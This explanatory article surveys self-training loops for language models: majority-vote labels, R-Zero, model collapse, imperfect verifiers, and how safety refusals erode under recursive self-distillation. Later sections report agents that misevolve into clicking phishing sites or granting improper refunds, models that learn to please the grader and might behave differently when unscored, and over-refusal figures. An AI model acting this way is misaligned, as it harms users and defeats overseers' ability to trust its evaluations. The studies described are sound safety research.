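When a model supplies its own labels, its mistakes enter the next round's training data. The first few rounds often help anyway, because the labels are right more often than single answers. Most experiments that run longer get their labels by voting. The model answers a question several times, the most common final answer becomes the label, and training rewards every attempt that matches it.

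### Majority votes as labels

Voting helps if the model is right more often than not. If each of N attempts is independently right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, is

Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k),

summed over every k that makes a majority, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of N. Take 15 attempts at a yes-or-no question. A model that is right 60% of the time wins the vote 79% of the time, but one that is right 40% of the time wins only 21% of the time. Adding more attempts pushes the first figure towards 100% and the second towards zero.

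*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) built a reinforcement learning loop on these votes and recomputed the labels as the model changed. The researchers expected the signal to stay useful as long as the vote was more accurate than a single attempt, which is one form of the generation-verification gap. Later work lists this loop among several whose gains stall or reverse when training continues.

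One reason is that the reward measures agreement, which can rise without any gain in accuracy. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, even if that answer is wrong. Rewarding a model with its own log-probability has the same effect.

A model can get an even higher reward by ignoring the question and always giving the same answer, because its attempts then agree perfectly. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model doing this after 846 steps of training on science questions. On a question about making a sugar solution of a given strength, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel and again answered 0. Every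 attempt agreed, so they all earned the full reward. GRPO can't correct this, because a group of equal rewards gives it no training signal.

Not every vote-based loop ends this way. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), it is unsettled when label-free training works, and some reported gains may come from test questions that leaked into training data or from rewards that had little to do with correctness.

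### R-Zero: one copy asks, another answers

R-Zero, a 2025 method, also does without a supply of questions. One copy of a language model, the *questioner*, writes mathematics problems, and another copy, the *solver*, answers them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, describe a round as follows:

1. The questioner writes a batch of questions. The solver answers each one several times, and the most common answer becomes the label.
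2. If a share s of the answers match the label, the question earns a reward of 1 − 2|s − ½|, minus a penalty for similar questions in the same batch. The questioner trains on this reward.
3. The updated questioner writes more questions, and the loop keeps those with s close to one half.
4. The solver answers the remaining questions again. Each answer earns 1 if it matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.

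With eight answers, a question earns 1 if four match the label, 0.5 if six match and 0 if all eight match. The rule is meant to find hard but solvable questions, but it also favours questions with unreliable labels. If the solver is equally likely to give the right answer or one particular wrong answer, the vote picks the wrong one half the time.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds some outside information to this loop. The questioner receives a few human-written examples, and the solver trains on medium-difficulty questions from both the questioner and a human-written set.

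### Fifteen rounds

Wang and colleagues ran six self-training methods for 15 rounds each, starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. All six improved, levelled off and then declined. The most detailed measurements come from a plain loop on MATH problems:

| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Distinct correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.6% | 73.8% | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.74 |
| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.64 |
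| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.41 |

Accuracy peaked in round 4. Wang and colleagues say the decline began in round 9, but their figures show accuracy had already fallen 4.7 points by round 8.

Four common warning signs fluctuated without tracking the decline: reward variance, policy entropy and two measures of text diversity. The number of distinct correct solutions did fall, but developers can count those only if they already know the correct answers.

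This run may not have been self-judged. The main text calls it R-Zero, but an appendix describes a plain loop that compared answers with the true ones. R-Zero is listed separately in the results, where it peaked in round 9 and had lost 4.4 points by round 15. If the appendix is right, checking against true answers didn't prevent this run's larger decline. The plain loop may have done worse because it lacked R-Zero's selection of questions and its penalty for repetition. The trend is more informative than the absolute scores, which are puzzling given that the paper reports 68.0% on MATH for the untrained model.

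### Measuring what is left to learn

Wang and colleagues looked for a warning in the training data itself. After each round, they fit a small language model with 160 million parameters to that round's questions and answers. The cost of a text is its average negative log-probability per token under this small model. The *learnable information gain* of round t is then

gain = average cost of round t's text − average cost of round t − 1's text,

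where the small model has trained only on round t − 1. If it fits that round perfectly, this equals

KL(round t, round t − 1) + entropy of round t − entropy of round t − 1.

Suppose the previous round's solutions used one method 90% of the time and another 10%, and the new round uses the two equally. The KL is 0.511 and the entropy rises by 0.368, so the gain is 0.879. If the solutions instead go from 50–50 to 90–10, the KL is 0.368 and the entropy falls by the same amount, so the gain is zero.

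A gain of zero can therefore mean that nothing has changed or that the solutions are narrowing. Either is a reason to stop, which may be why the measure works as a warning. A high gain is harder to interpret because new kinds of nonsense would also be unfamiliar to the small model.

In the plain loop, the gain reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. The stopping rule ends training once the gain has stayed below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. These are the accuracies it would have given, with the chosen round in brackets:

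| Loop | Best round in hindsight | Stopping rule | Round 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42.99 (4) | 42.99 (4) | 28.93 |
| STaR | 45.43 (9) | 44.87 (6) | 36.37 |
| SPIN | 47.55 (7) | 46.61 (6) | 37.41 |
| R-Zero | 48.74 (9) | 47.86 (8) | 44.32 |
| Average of all six | 47.15 | 46.32 | 39.01 |

The rule recovers most of the lost accuracy without any labelled data. A developer who has held-out problems with known answers could track accuracy on those instead, which gave a slightly better average of 47.01.

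The full method, ATRI, also gives more weight to questions and answers that are unfamiliar to the small model. It averaged 53.55 on seven mathematics tests, compared with 52.49 for the stopping rule alone and 50.18 with neither the rule nor the weighting. Adding outside problems that resembled the model's failures raised the average to 55.67.

The alarm also came one round before the peak with a Llama model and on programming tasks. But when a run switched from mathematics to programming, the alarm came two rounds too late. Wang and colleagues corrected this by refitting the small model on the new task.

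They also prove that a closed loop can't gain information about the skill it is trying to learn, although the model can get better at using the information it already has. This is because each new model depends only on the previous model and random noise, and processing a variable can't increase the information it contains about something else. An outside check adds another source of information, so the theorem wouldn't cover the plain loop if that loop used true answers.

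### Training too long on the same labels

The amount of training between relabellings matters too. Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, using a speech generator that needs labels for each speaker's emotion or for which words are emphasised. People had labelled only a small share of the recordings, and the model labelled the rest.

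To label a recording, the frozen model starts from an average of all possible labels. It adjusts this average to best explain the recording, then picks the nearest real label. The model then trains on both the human labels and its own, and the cycle repeats.

Sanders and colleagues tried 3, 10 and 50 *epochs*, or passes through the data, between relabellings. They measured label quality with the F1 score, which falls with both missed and false labels and equals 1 when there are neither. With 50 epochs and human labels for 1% of the emphasis data, F1 fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. With 50 epochs on the emotion data, the final labels were worse than the starting model's at every amount of human data. Ten epochs gave the most stable results, though three sometimes did better in late rounds.

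Networks tend to learn simple patterns first and memorise errors later. A network trained for a short round can therefore pick up the general pattern in mostly correct labels, while one trained for longer also learns the mistakes and repeats them at the next relabelling. Keeping the correct human labels in the training data throughout was not enough to prevent this.

Whether the loop helped also depended on how much human-labelled data it started with. For emotion, it brought no improvement with 50 labelled recordings, raised F1 from about 0.33 to 0.40 with 1% of the data labelled, and no longer helped with 20% labelled.

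### How rare cases vanish

Some loops have no labels or filter, and each model trains on the previous model's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls the resulting decline *model collapse*. Rare cases disappear first, and later models produce less and less variety until their output barely resembles the original data.

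Sampling error alone can make a model lose variety when it is trained repeatedly on its own outputs. If a value has a probability of 1 in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 misses it 37% of the time, and a model that fits that sample exactly will never produce the value again. Other values disappear in the same way until only one is left. Shumailov and colleagues show that each value's chance of being the last one left equals its share of the original data.

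This is where copying differs from policy improvement. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 70% of the time:

| Loop | What each round favours | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with an outside check | The right answer | Always right |
| Majority vote with many attempts | The more common answer | Always wrong |
| Copying without a filter | Neither answer | Always right in 30% of runs, always wrong in 70% |

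An outside check makes good behaviour more likely each round. When a policy only copies its own outputs, there is no improvement step, so the odds of good behaviour stay the same on average and any change is random.

The same thing happens when a Gaussian, or bell curve, is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. Each generation's mean and variance are estimated from M samples drawn from the previous generation's curve. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance eventually falls to zero, even though each generation's estimate of it is unbiased.

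The reason is that the errors multiply. A 20% overestimate followed by a 20% underestimate gives 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, which is less than 1. The average over many runs stays at 1 because a few runs end up with a very large variance, but a typical run shrinks. The geometric mean of the variance over many runs is:

| Samples per generation | After 10 generations | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
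| 10 | 0.32 | 0.00001 | Almost zero |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.36 | 0.00004 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The centre of the curve also drifts at random. Its expected squared distance from the starting point grows by 1/M of the original variance each generation, so with 100 samples per generation, it is typically about one original standard deviation away after 100 generations.

### Does this happen to language models?

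Shumailov and colleagues tested a small language model, OPT-125M, on Wikipedia text. They first trained it on real articles. Then they had it continue every passage and trained the next generation on those continuations. They measured *perplexity*, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

Training on real text cut perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity then rose by 20 to 28 points over later generations trained without real text. It rose only slightly when each generation kept a random 10% of the original data, but that version also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the real data. Both versions generated text by picking high-probability continuations instead of sampling at random, which would make the text less varied even without sampling error.

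Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) separated some of these causes in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*. In each of five rounds, they had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 questions and then trained it on its unfiltered answers.

A model already minimises the average loss on exact samples of its own output, so training on them does not systematically make it more confident. Likewise, in the Gaussian example, the expected variance stays constant and the damage comes from random errors.

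In practice, the model became more confident. The entropy of its answers fell by 60% over four rounds, while its accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. On the 20% of test questions where it was most confident, accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 80.0%.

The standard loop used truncated sampling and trained on each answer twice. Sumit and colleagues changed these settings one at a time:

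| Training | Share of entropy kept per round |
|---|---|
| Standard loop | 79.5% |
| No truncation | 85.6% |
| Half the answers, each used twice | 88.1% |
| Each answer used once | 94.4% |
| Each answer used once, no truncation | 100.3% |

Repetition caused most of the damage, as in the speech study. The half-data version took as many training steps as the version that used each answer once, so less training can't explain the whole difference. The last row comes from a single run.

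Truncation helped code generation in a single round of unfiltered training, but it reinforces itself over several rounds. The truncated sampler kept 81% of the model's entropy at first but only 64% after five rounds, because a more confident model has fewer alternatives above the cutoff.

### Keeping real data

Many model collapse experiments discard each generation's data and train only on the next generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) argued that real training sets grow instead, and found that adding synthetic data to the original data prevents collapse.

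The wandering mean shows why accumulating data helps. If every generation replaces the data, the expected squared error after n generations is about nσ²/M, where σ² is the variance, held fixed here for simplicity. If the data accumulate, generation n's new samples make up only 1/n of the total, so they add only about σ²/(n²M) to the expected squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds 1.65, so the expected squared error stays below 1.65σ²/M even as the share of real data approaches zero.

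A 2026 study in *Physical Review Letters* examined a family of simple statistical models that includes the Gaussian. According to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), these models always collapse under standard training in a closed loop, but adding one data point from outside prevents this, even with infinitely more synthetic data. Building a prior belief into the training also prevents collapse. The researchers saw a similar effect in one simple type of neural network but have not yet tested large ones.

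Real data can also make a model underconfident. When Sumit and colleagues replaced half of each round's answers with reference answers, accuracy stayed about the same, but the model's confidence fell well below its accuracy. Rescaling its probabilities corrected most of this.

### Ignoring what the model already predicts

Real and synthetic text are often hard to tell apart. *ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in 2026) avoids the need to separate them by changing the loss. A model usually gives higher probabilities to text it wrote itself, so the paper's *truncated cross-entropy* leaves out any token whose probability is already above a threshold, such as 0.9.

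In the Gaussian example, this means discarding samples near the centre. Dropping the 8% of samples closest to the mean raises the variance of the rest by about 8.6%, which is enough to cancel an 8% loss per generation. Dropping too many makes the variance grow without limit.

Their language-model experiments ran for six stages. At each stage, they regenerated all the earlier text with the latest model and added a fixed amount of new human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about 15%. With the new loss, models could train on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before their performance fell below a set level, so the loss delays collapse but does not eliminate it. In Sumit and colleagues' loop, the loss largely prevented overconfidence but did not make the model significantly better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

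Filtering by confidence has produced conflicting results. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model can avoid collapse by filtering its outputs with its own confidence scores. But when Sumit and colleagues kept the more confident half of each round's answers, the model became more overconfident than when they kept a random half. They did only one run with one selection rule, and a model can keep its variety while its confidence becomes less reliable.

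### How good does a verifier have to be?

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) argues that an outside verifier can prevent collapse without being perfect. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a check passes 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the model learns to copy the answers that pass, the odds of a right answer double each round, so accuracy rises to 75%, 86% and 92% over three rounds.

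Over many rounds, the verifier's blind spots matter more than its average accuracy. Yi and colleagues (2025) found that an external verifier brings early gains that later level off or reverse unless it is perfectly reliable. To see how, change the example so that 5% of the original answers contain a mistake that looks especially convincing and passes 90% of the time. The other 35% are ordinary mistakes, which still pass 40% of the time. If the model copies the filtered answers exactly, the results are:

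| Rounds | Right | Ordinary mistakes | Convincing mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 5 | 86% | 2% | 13% |
| 10 | 79% | Under 1% | 21% |
| 20 | 53% | Almost none | 47% |

Filtering quickly removes the ordinary mistakes, which hides the increase in convincing ones until after the fifth round. The verifier in this example never gets worse, but when a model judges its own answers, its blind spots can also grow as it trains on the mistakes it has accepted.

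## Can safe behaviour erode from round to round?

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. The loops described so far favour right answers or agreement with a hinted teacher, and neither goal prevents training from weakening those refusals. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, models became less safe as they trained on their own output, even when that output was initially harmless.

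### Models that trained on their own refusals

Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, studied what happens when the student becomes the new teacher after every update. They started from two open models, the 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and Phi-4. The training set contained only 20 harmful requests, all of which both models initially refused or answered safely.

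In each run, the teacher saw every request with the same short cue added. The researchers compared a word of praise, a remark unrelated to the request and, as a control, an instruction not to help. With the praise or the remark added, the original models complied with harmful requests about as often as without it, or less often.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the effect with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful questions that did not overlap with the training requests. Another model judged whether each answer complied or refused. Off-policy training, where the teacher writes the answers, had the largest effect. With praise as the cue, compliance rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 14B and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 14B. With the unrelated remark as the cue, Phi-4 14B reached 89%.

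On-policy training, where the student writes the answers, was slower and did less damage. Compliance reached 47% to 57% with praise, and 73% for Qwen3 14B with the unrelated remark. The control instruction lowered compliance or left it about the same.

The trained models did as well as before on school mathematics and on following instructions, so a developer who tracked only those skills would have noticed nothing. With much longer training, the models produced nonsense, such as endless repetitions of the cue, a failure that resembles model collapse.

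These figures show each run near its worst. The researchers excluded checkpoints where more than 5% of answers were nonsense, then chose the one that gave the most harmful answers on a separate set of questions. A developer who stopped training at an arbitrary point could see a smaller effect.

### Do the training requests have to be harmful?

When the researchers trained on randomly generated harmless requests in preliminary runs, the models stayed safe. Mixing harmless requests into the harmful ones gave much less protection. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench, with 20 training requests in each mixture and praise as the cue:

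| Training requests | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues write that the mixtures did less damage than harmful requests alone. That is true of Qwen3, but Phi-4 complied more often after on-policy training on any of the mixtures than after training on harmful requests alone. The learning rate and training length also varied between runs, and each mixture has only one trained model per loss, so the table can't show how the proportion of harmful requests affects the result.

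The researchers also searched for and found harmless requests that cause the problem by themselves. Off-policy training on these raised compliance on SORRY-Bench to 83% for Qwen3 and 70% for Phi-4. The same models reached only 24% and 21% on StrongREJECT, which scores how harmful the answers are. The two tests use different questions, but the gap in scores suggests that compliance on SORRY-Bench overstates how dangerous these models had become. The search also can't show how often a developer would come across such requests by accident.

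### Praise from simulated users

A fixed cue is artificial feedback, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues replaced it with messages from a simulated user, a frozen 8-billion-parameter model playing either an enthusiastic learner or a practical-minded reader. They instructed it to accept refusals and never push for an answer. In the on-policy version, the simulated user praised each answer the student gave. In the off-policy version, it stated a style preference before the teacher answered.

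Qwen3 14B's compliance rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. Praise for compliance partly explains the on-policy rise, because the simulated user had to praise every answer, including compliant ones once the student began to give them. It can't explain how the drift began, since the first answers were all refusals, and it doesn't apply off-policy, where the user wrote before seeing an answer.

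The experiment follows a method for learning from real conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gave the teacher the user's next message as a hint. If a user replies that an email should sound more formal, the teacher lowers the probability of the informal words in the original draft.

They trained four models on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with a reference model's, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score for following instructions rose from 83.9% to 85.0%. None of their main tests measured refusals, so these results don't show whether the models became safer or less safe.

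When the next message was unrelated to the answer, it barely changed the teacher's predictions. An unrelated remark did harm in the other study, but that may be because even a tiny change can matter if it points the same way in every update. Real users change the subject in many different ways. The real conversations also used answers written by the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the training text didn't change as the student did.

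Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish well-meant feedback from manipulation. It can also change a model quickly. In a summarising task with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons after 50 interactions. When the user's preference was reversed after 250 interactions, the model's summaries soon changed to match.

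### A small shift that compounds

Two control experiments show that the drift depends on updating the teacher. Abdel Sadek and colleagues fine-tuned the original models on the first teacher's 20 safe answers, and compliance fell slightly. They also ran off-policy self-distillation with the teacher frozen from the start, and compliance did not rise. Repeated training on a few safe answers is therefore not enough to cause the drift.

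Their proposed explanation is that the cue slightly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of an answer, and each update builds on the last. Suppose a model starts 1% of its answers with something other than a refusal, and the cue multiplies the odds of this by 1.1. A student that copies a frozen teacher ends up at 1.1%. If the student becomes the teacher after each round, the odds are multiplied by 1.1 each round, so the share of answers that don't start with a refusal reaches about half after 48 rounds and 99% after 100.

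This example is too simple, because the harmless cues did not make the original models more compliant. If only the cues' initial effect on compliance had compounded, the models would have stayed as safe as they were or become safer, so the first changes must have been of some other kind. For example, the cues could have made the usual refusal phrases less likely and less common openings more likely, and those openings could later have led to compliance. The control cue was an instruction not to help, which makes the usual refusal phrases more likely. That would explain why it was safe.

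The evidence for this account is the KL divergence between the trained model's predictions and the original's at each position in an answer. It grew during training and was largest in the first few tokens, which earlier research had found are the ones safety training mainly affects. But almost any model that switched from refusing to complying would show this pattern, because the opening words largely determine whether it refuses or complies. A better test would leave the first few tokens out of the loss, as Shenfeld and colleagues did to remove stray phrases, and check whether the model still refuses.

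Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeated the off-policy experiment with six Qwen3 models and found a stronger effect in larger ones. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, became slightly safer, while the largest, with 32 billion, became 64 points more compliant on SORRY-Bench. Smaller models complied more often to begin with, so they had less room for an increase, but this can't explain why the smallest became safer. The researchers suggest that extra text changes a larger model's predictions more. SDPO's advantage over GRPO also grew with model size, so the ability that makes self-distillation useful may make this failure worse.

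The experiments don't cover models above 32 billion parameters or more than two model families. None of the runs used hints meant to improve a skill such as programming, so it is unknown whether refusals would erode in the loops developers have most reason to use.

### Using self-generated data to make a model safer

Self-generated data can also strengthen refusals. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, worked with reasoning models, which often become less safe as they learn to solve harder problems. Their method has four steps:

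1. A frozen copy of the model receives harmful requests, along with an instruction saying that the request is harmful and that it should refuse.
2. The same copy answers harmless requests without the instruction.
3. A separate safety classifier discards unsafe answers.
4. The model trains on the remaining answers, with the instruction removed.

The table compares this with training on plain refusals that contain no reasoning. Lower is better in every column except the last, which averages four tests of mathematics and science:

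| Qwen3 model | Training | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, StrongREJECT | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | None | 68.4% | 66.5% | 5.2% | 45.0% |
| 0.6B | Plain refusals | 43.9% | 11.8% | 83.6% | 40.6% |
| 0.6B | ThinkSafe | 40.4% | 33.9% | 6.4% | 44.0% |
| 1.7B | None | 52.7% | 36.1% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| 1.7B | Plain refusals | 38.5% | 5.8% | 61.6% | 64.0% |
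| 1.7B | ThinkSafe | 28.7% | 9.6% | 2.0% | 64.4% |

Plain refusals worked better on StrongREJECT, but the models then refused most of the harmless requests in the test. ThinkSafe largely avoided refusing harmless requests, but the smaller model still gave harmful answers to 40% of the HarmBench requests.

Lee and colleagues also compared ThinkSafe with SafeChain, which uses the same requests but takes its answers from a larger model. SafeChain increased the share of harmful answers on StrongREJECT for both models. For the 1.7B model, the share rose from 36.1% to 57.5%. Safe answers from a stronger model can therefore be worse training data than the model's own answers.

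Their explanation uses the same identity as filtering for correct answers. Let p be the model's distribution over answers to a request, α the share that the classifier accepts, and p⁺ the distribution restricted to accepted answers. For any distribution r that contains only accepted answers,

KL(r, p) = −ln α + KL(r, p⁺).

The second term is zero only when r = p⁺, so the model's own accepted answers are the safe target that requires the least change. Any other set of safe answers, including answers from a larger model, adds to the KL.

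The refusal instruction also adds to the KL, because it changes the mix of safe answers. If the model's own safe answers are 75% brief refusals and 25% explanations, and the instruction makes the split even, the extra KL is 0.144, but many more answers pass the filter. A small KL means the target is close to the original model, but it doesn't guarantee that the trained model will keep its skills.

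Unlike the harmful loop, ThinkSafe uses a hint that pushes directly towards refusal, keeps the teacher frozen, and checks the answers with an outside classifier. The two controls with an unchanging source of safe answers suggest that the frozen teacher matters, and the control cue suggests that the content of the hint does too. Lee and colleagues generate their data only once, so their results don't show whether the gains would last if the trained model produced the next dataset.

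### Safety loss in agents that train themselves

Loops that aim to improve a skill can also weaken safety. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call harmful changes in agents that modify themselves *misevolution*. They tested models before and after several kinds of self-training, including Absolute Zero, in which a model invents programming tasks and learns by solving them. Every model trained on self-generated data became less safe.

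Shao and colleagues measured the safety of two 7-billion-parameter Absolute Zero models every ten steps for 200 steps and found a clear downward trend. Another agent, which learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures, refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites before training, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

Safety declined even when the self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Absolute Zero checks answers by running code, which only shows whether a program works. A short round of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level.

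These results come closer to normal use than training on 20 harmful requests, but their cause is less clear. Ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, so the decline may have little to do with the model having produced its own training data. Some of the Absolute Zero runs also started from base models, which have had little safety training to lose.

Shao and colleagues found a different kind of drift in a customer-service agent that stored past cases in memory while its weights stayed fixed. Its behaviour was stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, its memory linked refunds with high ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers jumped.

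### Learning to please the grader

Reinforcement learning can build a similar link into a model's weights. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's output. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model behaves just like one that follows the developers' intentions.

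To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. One copy read that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other read the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The models were early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training:

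| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. The same trend appeared on average across 14 programming tests, where the documents concerned harmless choices such as single or double quotation marks. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and the law, the models' preferences changed much less over the run. This makes it unlikely that the later models had simply become more responsive to the documents.

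The effect may not be universal. vigji (2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

The variety of the training tasks may partly explain such differences. In a simple mathematical model, *Physics of RL* finds that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to take over. Suppose 1,000 updates cover ten kinds of task equally. A trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in 100 updates, while the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all 1,000. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

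This drift differs from the loss of refusals in self-distillation, where no reward favoured harmful answers and the change appeared on ordinary safety tests. A reward-seeking model could pass those tests, because it may expect a grader to reward refusals, and then act differently when it believes no one is scoring it. Freezing the teacher kept the self-distilled models safe, but in reinforcement learning the reward itself creates the pressure to drift. Højmark and colleagues warn that penalising bad behaviour may only teach the model what the grader checks.
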